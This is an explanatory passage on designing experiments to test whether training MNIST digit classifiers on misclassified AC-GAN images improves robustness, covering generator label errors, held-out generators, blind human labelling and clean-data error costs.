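A classifier trained on generated images could also learn the generator's labelling mistakes. If 13% of the images show a different digit from the one requested, a classifier that read every digit correctly would match the requested label on 87% of them. One that scores 95% has learned to repeat some of the generator's mistakes, and doing so raises its score.

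Testing a classifier on images from the same generator that supplied its training images is reasonable if the question is only about that generator. Gowal and colleagues did this deliberately in one experiment, treating BigGAN's images as the real distribution. They trained classifiers on 99% blurry samples and 1% BigGAN images, then tested them on new BigGAN images. Larger networks benefited more as the 1% covered more classes, which helped explain why imperfect training images can be useful. The experiment did not measure robustness on photographs.

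To test whether training on misclassified AC-GAN images makes a digit classifier more robust, a researcher could train three classifiers with the same network design, ordinary augmentation and amount of training. The first would train on real digits only, the second on real digits plus random AC-GAN samples, and the third on real digits plus the same number of AC-GAN images found by searching for misclassifications. Comparing the second and third would show how much of any gain comes from the search.

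The researcher then needs a separately trained generator for testing, preferably of another type, such as a diffusion model. The researcher also needs to search for new failures in each classifier, because a classifier can learn to handle old failures without becoming safer, as Dunn and colleagues found through repeated retraining.

Each search should start from the same 1,000 latent vectors and take the same number of steps. People should then label the images that fooled a classifier, without knowing which classifier it was. Suppose they confirm 400 failures for the classifier trained on real digits, 380 for the one trained with added random samples and 200 for the one trained with added search failures. Training on search failures would then have halved confirmed failures on an unfamiliar generator, and random samples would explain little of the gain. If the classifier trained with search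 failures instead had 390 confirmed failures on the unfamiliar generator, but only 20 in a new search of the original AC-GAN, it would mostly have adapted to that AC-GAN.

As the classifier improves, the search may turn more 7s into real 1s. Without these human labels, the apparent success rate could therefore stay at 90% even while the classifier made fewer genuine mistakes.

Finally, all three classifiers need testing on real digits that neither they nor the generators trained on. Two generators trained on the same images may both leave out 1s with serifs, so testing with images from a separate generator can still miss a classifier's weakness on those digits. Tests on real digits also show how many errors the defence adds when there is no attack. An extra 130 errors per 10,000 digits, as in Poursaeed and colleagues' MNIST test, would be hard to justify for a postcode reader that nobody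 is trying to attack.
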